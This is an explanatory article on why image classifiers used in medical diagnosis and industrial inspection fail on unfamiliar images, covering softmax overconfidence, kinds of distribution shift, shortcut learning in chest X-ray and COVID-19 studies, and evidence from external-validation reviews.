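# How AI image classifiers fail on unfamiliar images in diagnosis and inspection, and how human experts compare

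## What an image classifier does with an image unlike its training data

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Hospitals use classifiers to help read X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides, and manufacturers use them to find faulty parts. The best classifiers match specialists on images that resemble their training images. Accuracy often falls on other images, such as those from a different scanner, those showing a disease absent from the training set, or those taken at a bad angle. The output may give no sign of trouble, because the program returns a category and a probability for any picture. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for images that differ from the training images in a way that can make the answer unreliable.

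In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers for three tasks. The chest X-ray classifier, trained on 5,213 images, chose between an enlarged heart and no finding. The skin classifier, trained on 25,266 images, sorted photographs of lesions into malignant and benign. The factory classifier, trained on only 286 images, sorted pictures of metal nuts into four classes: no defect, bent, flipped and scratched.

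Each of these lists is closed. If a patient has a collapsed lung and a heart of normal size, the classifier will still return "enlarged heart" or "no finding", though both are wrong. Longer lists have the same limit. *Uni-Med* (2024) lists the seven classes in DermaMNIST, a public set of skin images, as melanoma, two groups of early or slow-growing cancers, ordinary moles and three kinds of benign growth. Psoriasis fits none of them. Commercial products share this design. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe their company's current models as trained to identify a predefined set of findings. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review of the obstacles to medical AI, warns that a program designed to always give an opinion may give a wrong one on a lesion it has no pattern for.

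### From raw scores to probabilities

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. CheXNet, the chest X-ray network that *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses as its typical example, has 121 layers of weights. The network is trained on images that someone, usually a specialist, has labelled with the correct class. For each image, it computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class, usually by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.06 when the correct class has a probability of 0.94, and about 3 when it has a probability of 0.05.

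Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a skin classifier has three classes and a photograph yields scores of 4, 1 and 0.

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| Melanoma | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
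| Vascular lesion | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |
| Total | | 58.32 | 1.000 |

The probabilities for the three classes must sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The figure of 0.94 therefore means that a mole is by far the most likely of the three, assuming the picture shows one of them. If someone uploads a photograph of a shoe, and its edges and colours happen to produce scores of 4, 1 and 0, the classifier again answers "mole, 94%". Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same answer, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A picture that scores badly on every class can therefore receive as high a probability as a textbook mole. Training doesn't correct this, because the penalty covers only labelled training images, and none of them shows a shoe.

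*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proved a result about networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Under a very mild condition, moving an input far enough from the training data in almost any direction can bring the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens because, far enough out, the network's scores grow in proportion to the distance. In the softmax example, doubling the scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997. The proof does not directly apply to images, a limitation stated in the paper, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values cannot.

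*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such examples mislead, because a deep network filters its input for features relevant to its task, and its confidence partly reflects how strong those features are and how familiar their combination is. On this account, the shoe would often get a lower top probability than a real mole. That seems right as a tendency, but it is not guaranteed. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) motivate *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, by observing that models are often highly confident in entirely wrong answers on unfamiliar data.

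### Kinds of unfamiliar image

Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), does not. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) describes an everyday case in which a patient sends a dermatologist several photographs of one skin condition. The classifier gets the standard view right but often misclassifies, with apparent confidence, photographs with a different angle, distance or lighting. A new scanner, a different tissue stain or a surgeon's ink mark beside a lesion can cause similar errors.

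Semantic shift means that the image shows a class absent from training, as with the collapsed lung. Anthony and colleagues used another example, metal nuts with ink on them, which their four-class classifier had not been trained on. They also tested ink on skin, but counted it as covariate shift. The two labels are consistent because the type of shift depends on the question the classifier has to answer. Ink next to a mole doesn't change whether the mole is malignant or benign, whereas ink on a new metal nut is itself a defect, and it isn't one of the classifier's four classes.

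In a prevalence shift, how common each class is, p(y), changes, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a skin classifier developed on a collection in which half the lesions are malignant may be used in a general practice where only one in a hundred is. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) lists sample selection, season and geography among the common causes. Every photograph from that practice may look ordinary, so checking images individually would not reveal the problem.

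In practice, the shifts occur together. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* gives the example of a model trained at one large cancer centre and then moved to a community hospital, where the scanners, contrast protocols, patients and disease rates may all differ.

Researchers also grade unfamiliar images by how hard they are to tell apart from the training images, from near-OOD (hard) to far-OOD (easy). In one benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, the classifier distinguishes healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. Scans of the same type from a scanner not used in training count as covariate shift. Brains with stroke damage or large tumours are near-OOD, and scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD.

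No fixed boundary separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Anthony and colleagues explain that drawing an absolute line in advance would require a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the degree of unfamiliarity is itself hard to define, because shifts vary in severity and can be entangled with one another. Research groups therefore draw the line in different places. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) classes images from a different imaging modality as far-OOD, while Gutbrod and colleagues class brain CT scans as near-OOD for a classifier trained on MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues also cite a review by Hong and colleagues, which objects that a strict reading of the usual categories would group a low-contrast X-ray with a CT scan because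 the disease labels are unchanged in both, even though an X-ray classifier may cope with the first and will probably fail on the second.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether covariate shift, a change in how a known class looks, counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, a study of OOD detection on everyday photographs, treat an altered picture of a known class as familiar because a good classifier ought to get it right. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag such pictures too, because medical training data are often too limited for a classifier to learn to handle every variation. The second position is safer for a clinic, since poor lighting can make a program miss a melanoma even when it was trained to recognize melanoma. Because of this disagreement, two papers may both report results on "near-OOD" images but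 have tested quite different kinds of images.

### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that a reader, human or machine, labels abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images labeled normal. A classifier outputs a number, so both depend on the threshold above which an image counts as abnormal. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

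AUROC is also used to evaluate OOD detectors, methods that score how unfamiliar an image is. Here it measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Papers on detectors usually also report the false positive rate at 95% (FPR at 95%), which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. A lower rate is better. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept a large share of unfamiliar images at that threshold.

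When an alarm goes off, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on prevalence, and none of these figures measures it. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report a competition to find early cancer in endoscopy images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that leads to cancer in well under 1% of patients a year. The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920. At 90% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 0.320, or about one correct alarm in three, on the full test set, in which 3,232 of some 26,400 images were abnormal. The organisers then resampled the abnormal images to one for every hundred normal ones, which they took as the realistic ratio, and the value fell to 0.035, or about one correct alarm in 29. The figures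 imply that the same model flagged roughly a quarter of the normal images in both calculations, but there were far fewer cancers among the alarms in the second.

AUROC does not depend on how rare abnormal images are, because it compares one abnormal image with one normal image, but it can change when the images look different. A University of Tokyo team's model averaged an AUROC of about 0.95 on held-out parts of the competition's training set, which came from two Dutch centres, but scored 0.77 on a separate development set. Jaspers and colleagues attributed the drop to the difficulty of generalising across imaging conditions and hospitals.

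A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the images to which it gives a probability of 0.94, about 94% belong to the class. Prevalence shift, a change in how common each class is, makes these probabilities wrong, and Bayes' rule can correct them. Suppose a calibrated skin classifier, developed on equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, gives a lesion a 0.90 probability of malignancy, or odds of 9 to 1. In a practice where one lesion in a hundred is malignant, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99 and the probability is about 0.08. Godau and colleagues tested the effect on 30 medical classification tasks and found that calibration generally worsened as the mismatch in prevalence grew. A correction that used only an estimate of the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets,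 only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. The correction assumes that each class looks as it did before, so it does not account for the effects of a different scanner.

Comparing people with machines also requires two ideas from signal detection theory. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an observer separates abnormal images from normal ones. It is the difference between the average evidence of abnormality the observer perceives in each kind, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before calling an image abnormal. Under the theory's usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, a radiologist with a d′ of 2 and a criterion midway between the averages catches 84% of abnormal images and clears 84% of normal ones. If she requires half a standard deviation more evidence, perhaps because she expects to find nothing, she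 catches 69% and clears 93%. She then misses nearly twice as many abnormal images, although her d′ is unchanged. A classifier also has a d′, and its threshold is its criterion, though often nobody has chosen it. Roughly three quarters of the papers that Godau and colleagues surveyed reported no rule for turning scores into decisions, which presumably means that the class with the highest score was selected by default.

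Researchers hold four main views on classifiers' failures on unfamiliar images, and these views partly overlap. The first is that classifiers learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no stable link to the disease or defect. Researchers who hold the second view attribute the failures to too little variety in the training data, and expect broader data and larger models to fix them. The third view is that classifiers will always encounter some unfamiliar images, so they need a check that recognises these images and refers them to a person. The fourth is that experts also miss what they do not expect, so a fair judgement of classifiers has to count experts' errors too.

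## The view that classifiers fail because they learn the wrong cues

The training penalty does not depend on which part of the image the classifier used. Suppose most of the pneumonia X-rays in a collection come from one hospital, whose machines leave a faint pattern in the corners. A classifier can lower its penalty by detecting that pattern, just as it can by detecting cloudy lungs. The pattern may even be easier to learn, since it looks the same in every image from that hospital, while pneumonia varies. Developers usually test a classifier on images they set aside at random before training, but this does not expose the problem because those images carry the same pattern. On this view, ordinary training can produce a classifier that fails at a new hospital, even when the developers made no mistake.

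### Equal test scores, different cues

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) defined part of this problem precisely in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that score about equally well on images held back from training. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and the equations give no basis for choosing among them.

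A toy classifier shows how this leads to failure. Suppose an X-ray has two features, cloudy lungs (C) and a corner mark (M), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the training data, every pneumonia image has both features and every healthy image has neither. The classifier computes a score, aC + bM − 2, and converts it to a probability of pneumonia with the two-class form of softmax, 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Any weights a and b that add up to 4 give every pneumonia image a probability of 0.88 and every healthy image 0.12. These classifiers all have the same penalty and the same test results, but they give different probabilities for a pneumonia patient at a hospital whose X-rays have no corner mark.

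| Weight on cloudy lungs (a) | Weight on corner mark (b) | Pneumonia, training hospital | Pneumonia, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All of these rows fit the data equally well. The outcome depends on incidental details, such as the random starting values of the weights.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real systems. They trained a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. On a type of camera absent from the training data, the ten AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The evidence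 from ten skin classifiers was weaker. Their accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied somewhat more than chance would predict (p = 0.03), a result they describe as exploratory. The effect was clearest in fifty classifiers of everyday photographs. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

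D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the shortcut improves predictions on the training data. Any classifier that fits such data as well as possible has to use the shortcut, so repeated training runs should all produce the same defect, and developers need different data. When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the classifiers it could produce may be sound, and developers could look for them by testing candidates on deliberately altered or unfamiliar images.

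### Pneumonia, ink and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether X-ray networks worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They say they were the first to do so. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels also counted cases in which a radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia. A network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and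 0.717 on NIH images. Neither network did significantly worse on Indiana images than on new images from its own training source.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a test set that pooled their images. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. The pooled score was higher because it also compared patients across hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so a rule can do well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. Zech and colleagues put that rule's AUROC at 0.861. The pooled test therefore overstated the network's performance. Pooling the training data did not make the network worse elsewhere, since it scored 0.815 in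 Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network did there.

To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
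| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals differed more, the network did better on their patients, and the gap between those scores and its scores in Indiana grew. The statistical evidence for the gaps is strong, but it is less certain that performance in Indiana itself fell, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images and the margins of error for its scores overlap.

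D'Amour and colleagues report that Winkler and colleagues (2019) found a skin-lesion network relying strongly on surgical markings, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study of melanoma, says that the network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings beside them, and that its specificity fell significantly. D'Amour and colleagues class this as structural failure. The markings reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use them. In practice, the classifier is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement, and the lesion may not be marked yet.

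COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case. Many groups trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network did well on held-back images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones. They had not expected this, because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The gap persisted with simpler networks, and when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if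 a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to find which cues the network used. Chest X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these changed the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four changed the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds. These edits covered very few images, but they show directly that irrelevant cues could dominate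 the network's prediction.

The network could also learn real signs of disease. When the researchers used a second network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the markers and image borders but also made the lungs more opaque. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish images may have come from shortcuts, since patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of the network's performance reflected the disease, although they measured only the half that was lost on the Spanish images.

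DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that training involves chance, so a single published training procedure can produce a range of models. His team therefore audited hundreds of them. He told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. The case is evidence about how classifiers learn and does not document harm to patients.

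### Seven networks and four collections of X-rays

Later network designs did not remove the problem. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs, from the older ResNet50 to the more recent ConvNeXt, on each of four public collections. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. The labels covered pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs and "no finding". Because the direction of the X-ray beam is a known source of trouble, the researchers kept only images taken from back to front. They split each collection by patient and tested all 28 networks on all four collections. Averaging their published AUROCs over the seven designs gives these figures:

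| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | **0.86** | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 | **0.81** | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The networks averaged 0.88 on the collection used for training (in bold) and 0.63 on the others. They transferred fairly well between some pairs of collections, such as PadChest and ChestX-ray14, but performed close to chance on other transfers.

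Rafferty and colleagues also set a decision threshold for each condition on the training collection and used the same threshold on the other collections, as a hospital that buys a finished product often would. Averaged over the six labels, ResNet50 trained on PadChest had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 72% on PadChest. On CheXpert its sensitivity was 99.7% and its specificity 0.5%, so it flagged almost every image. Rafferty and colleagues attribute much of the decline to poor calibration, meaning that the scores shift and the old threshold no longer fits. Poor calibration cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUROCs also fell, and AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set.

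Bad labels might also explain the losses. Computer programs had extracted most of the labels from written reports and sometimes labelled "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each agreed with the labels less than 60% of the time. The sample gave every label equal weight, so this is not an error rate for the whole collection, but such labels make any score hard to interpret. But random errors alone don't account for the pattern in the table. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same labelling program. Networks trained on CheXpert predicted its labels with an average AUROC of 0.81, while networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.52 on the same test images. Since the CheXpert labels were predictable from the images, the MIMIC-CXR networks must have learned something that did not carry over. These losses are also much larger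 than those Zech and colleagues found between hospitals, and the study does not isolate the reason.

Networks that scored similarly on the collection they were trained on sometimes scored very differently on others. ResNet50 and the deeper ResNet101, both trained on CheXpert, scored 0.828 and 0.816 on CheXpert but 0.590 and 0.880 on PadChest. Underspecification would lead to such differences, although these two networks differ in more than their random starting values. No design scored best on every collection. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the pairing of training and test collections matters more than the choice of network. DeGrave's co-author Janizek similarly told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect on the COVID-19 models, while better data had a sizeable effect.

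### Why a detectable cue may go unused

Rafferty and colleagues also trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from. It was correct for every MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 image, 99.9% of PadChest images and 89.7% of CheXpert images, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The images evidently carry strong marks of their origin, such as text, contrast settings or the effects of image processing. Zech and colleagues found a similar result in 2018, when a network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

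These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that diagnostic networks use it, because researchers trained the source classifiers specifically to find the source. Also, each diagnostic network in the four-collection study trained on images from only one collection. A mark that appears on every CheXpert image cannot help separate CheXpert's sick patients from its healthy ones, so training does not reward using it. The mark becomes a useful shortcut when developers pool collections with different disease rates, as in the COVID-19 studies.

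Shortcuts can still exist inside a single collection if some cue varies with the disease. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to separate ward X-rays from emergency-department X-rays, and it made no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. A pneumonia classifier trained only at Mount Sinai could therefore have improved its predictions by recognising the machine. A source classifier that distinguishes Boston from Stanford doesn't test for shortcuts within one hospital.

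*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more relevant check, which tests whether a specific irrelevant property separates positive from negative images within a COVID-19 collection. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check also shows only that a shortcut is available. To show that a classifier uses it, researchers have to change the cue while leaving the disease alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, or change how strongly the cue predicts the disease and retrain, as Zech and colleagues did with the pneumonia rates. Rafferty and colleagues did neither, so shortcuts are a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of their losses.

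### Cues that carry real information about risk

Some of the cues that researchers call shortcuts do help predict disease. A patient on a Mount Sinai ward was more likely to have pneumonia than one in the emergency department, with odds of about 0.70 against 0.49. If the appearance of the lungs doubles the odds, the correct probability is 58% on the ward and 49% in the emergency department. A classifier that ignores the ward gives both patients the same probability and is therefore less accurate. DeGrave similarly told the Allen School that a model which infers COVID-19 risk from a patient's apparent age is using a shortcut that is "not wrong per se". But he objected that the doctor would not expect the inference and could not see it.

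A hidden inference can also lead a doctor to count the same fact twice. A doctor who assumes that the 58% reflects only the lungs may raise it again, to about 67%, because the patient is on a ward. Giving the classifier the ward as an explicit input, or leaving the doctor to account for it, would avoid the error without discarding the information.

The accuracy lost by removing a cue also depends on which patients are being compared. The jointly trained pneumonia network appeared to gain a great deal from recognising the hospital, but the gain vanished within each hospital, and doctors do not need a program to rank a patient in New York against one at the NIH. Recognising the ward does improve accuracy, but only while the ward remains linked to the disease. Age is likely to remain a risk factor at the next hospital, whereas the brand of the X-ray machine can become misleading as soon as a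 department replaces its equipment.

One experiment removed a cue that carries medical information. In bedside X-rays, the beam usually passes from front to back because the patient is too ill to stand, so its direction partly reflects how sick the patient is. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), Janizek and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier to give answers that did not depend on the beam's direction. It performed better than a standard classifier on X-rays from an outside hospital. For that cue and that hospital, the gain in reliability outweighed the lost information, which is evidence against a general rule that removing such cues reduces accuracy.

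The objection also assumes that a more accurate classifier is more useful. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the drain, which is easier to detect than the collapse. This link is medically real and likely to hold at almost any hospital, so a classifier that detects drains could pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals. But it would miss patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, because they have no drain.

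## The view that more varied data and larger models will close the gap

A classifier can use a corner mark to detect pneumonia only if the mark tends to appear with pneumonia in its training images. Many researchers therefore expect failures on unfamiliar images to become rarer as training collections include more hospitals, devices and populations. Cues that work at only one site would stop being useful, and fewer images would be unfamiliar. Some researchers also hope that larger networks that first learn from millions of unlabelled images will help, since features that describe tissue or lungs in general should also work at a new hospital.

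### How variety changes what a classifier learns

Images from a second hospital can shift the toy pneumonia classifier, which weighs cloudy lungs against a corner mark, towards using the lungs. On the original images, a version that used only the lungs and a version that used only the mark had the same penalty, about 0.13 per image. Suppose a second hospital, whose machines leave no mark, contributes X-rays of both sick and healthy patients. The lungs-only version gives each new pneumonia image a 0.88 probability of pneumonia, so its penalty stays at 0.13. The mark-only version gives the same images a probability of 0.12, which raises its penalty to 2.13, so training now favours the lungs.

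Pooling images from different hospitals works only if their disease rates don't differ too much. Otherwise, the model can predict disease by recognizing which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues' pooled training improved performance in Indiana, which suggests that some difference in rates is tolerable.

Developers can also add variety through augmentation, in which a program makes copies of the training images with different colours, brightness or angles and keeps the labels. If the colour of a tissue slide changes at random, it no longer predicts the label, so a classifier that relies on it scores worse in training. Stain normalisation instead removes variety by converting every slide to one standard colour scheme. Both methods handle only the kinds of variation that developers can identify and imitate. Recolouring a slide, for example, does not reproduce the effects of another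 laboratory's way of cutting the tissue.

A foundation model is a large network that learns general patterns from a broad collection of images before developers train it for a particular diagnosis. This first stage, pre-training, usually needs no labels. In one common method, a program takes two crops of the same picture, alters their colours, and penalises differences between the network's outputs for them. The network turns any image into a long list of numbers, called features. Developers then train a small classifier on these features, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole network from scratch.

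Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, has many such models. Their pre-training slides come from many laboratories, scanners and staining protocols. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that the models should therefore cope better with such differences than networks pre-trained on everyday photographs. It adds that the evidence is mixed, because an independent benchmark found that the pathology models' performance still varied appreciably between sites.

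Adding more slides may not close the gap, because the training method would still reward features that record the stain or the scanner. The network is trained to match crops of the same slide, which share a stain and a scanner as well as a tissue type, so features that record the stain can help it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this kind of training rewards any recurring structure, including technical traces.

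Several results nonetheless support this view. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, using deliberately varied stains and scanners. Three foundation models held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that the diversity of the pre-training data matters more than its volume. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, credit diverse data with making the largest models more robust to new scanners and stains, even though developers had not trained the models specifically for such robustness.

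### Losses in external validation

External validation means testing a model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that externally validated algorithms for diagnosis from radiological images alone. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) scored lower on the external data. The drop was at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

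The other 16 algorithms did as well or better on external data, but this does not prove that they generalise. In the study with the largest gain, the external images came from a public breast ultrasound collection that contained very straightforward examples.

Yu and colleagues also looked for study features associated with smaller drops in performance and found none. In their review, neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions it came from had a statistically significant effect on external performance, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, although they noted that earlier research had linked larger datasets to better generalisation.

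That finding is weak evidence against the optimistic view. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the algorithms dealt with different organs and diseases and the studies used different performance measures. With studies this varied, the review could easily have missed a moderate benefit from training on data from more hospitals. The developers with the most data may also have attempted harder problems. A better test would be to train one network design on data from one, two, five and ten hospitals, keep the disease rates equal, and evaluate every version at the same outside hospital. The review also covers only the period before foundation models became common. Still, its finding gives hospitals good reason not to accept a large, multi-centre training set as a substitute for a local test.

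A more recent review reaches a similar conclusion, but its evidence is poor. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, a preprint from July 2026, covers 100 studies published between January 2016 and May 2026. It included only peer-reviewed papers in English that applied machine learning to human medical images and reported an AUROC on both internal and external data. About a third of the studies used retinal photographs, a third chest X-rays and a third CT scans. In each group, the median loss in AUROC on external data was about 0.09, unweighted by the studies' size or precision.

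The preprint then describes an attempt to predict each study's loss from 13 features, including training-set size, network type and whether the data came from more than one institution. The predictions were worse than guessing the average loss for every study. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches that guess, the full set of features scored −0.61. In 1,000 random resamples, the analysis selected augmentation as informative about 65% of the time, multi-centre training 13% and training-set size 4%. Since the features together did not predict the loss, these percentages do not show that augmentation reduces it.

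These numbers are hard to trust. The literature search supposedly returned exactly 100 records, all of which met the criteria, which would be extraordinary for a search covering ten years of medical AI. One table marks six of the 13 features as "not extracted", although the prediction supposedly used them. The preprint does not list the studies it included, and its funding statement still contains a drafting note. The median of 0.09 may be about right, but it is safer to rely on Yu and colleagues' figures.

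In *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 peer-reviewed studies and report that performance fell by 10–25% on populations absent from training. The most common remedies, such as adapting a trained model to the new population, improved performance by 5–15%, but external validation did not confirm those gains. They included only studies that explicitly addressed population differences, so the 10–25% range may overstate the typical loss. They also found that researchers rely heavily on large public collections from a few regions, with little data from low- and middle-income countries. An optimist can therefore fairly argue that medical AI has not yet had truly broad data. Several million images from similar hospitals may contain less useful variety than a much smaller collection from many countries.

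Airport security has the same difficulty with its baggage scanners, which differ in viewing geometry, resolution and the artificial colours they use to show materials (*On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, 2021). *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) reports that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested programs for finding prohibited items on three public baggage collections, and that shifts in the data and heavy clutter substantially reduced detection. Another group built DML-Net to align what a program learns across several collections. This narrowed the differences between them, but according to *CRaFT-XDet*, which proposes a rival method, it did not fully separate an item's appearance from the scanner's characteristics.

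### What an average can hide

In many tests, the models that score best on familiar images also score best on unfamiliar ones. However, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large groups of images for which higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that improving a model's ordinary accuracy will make it safer for all patients at new hospitals.

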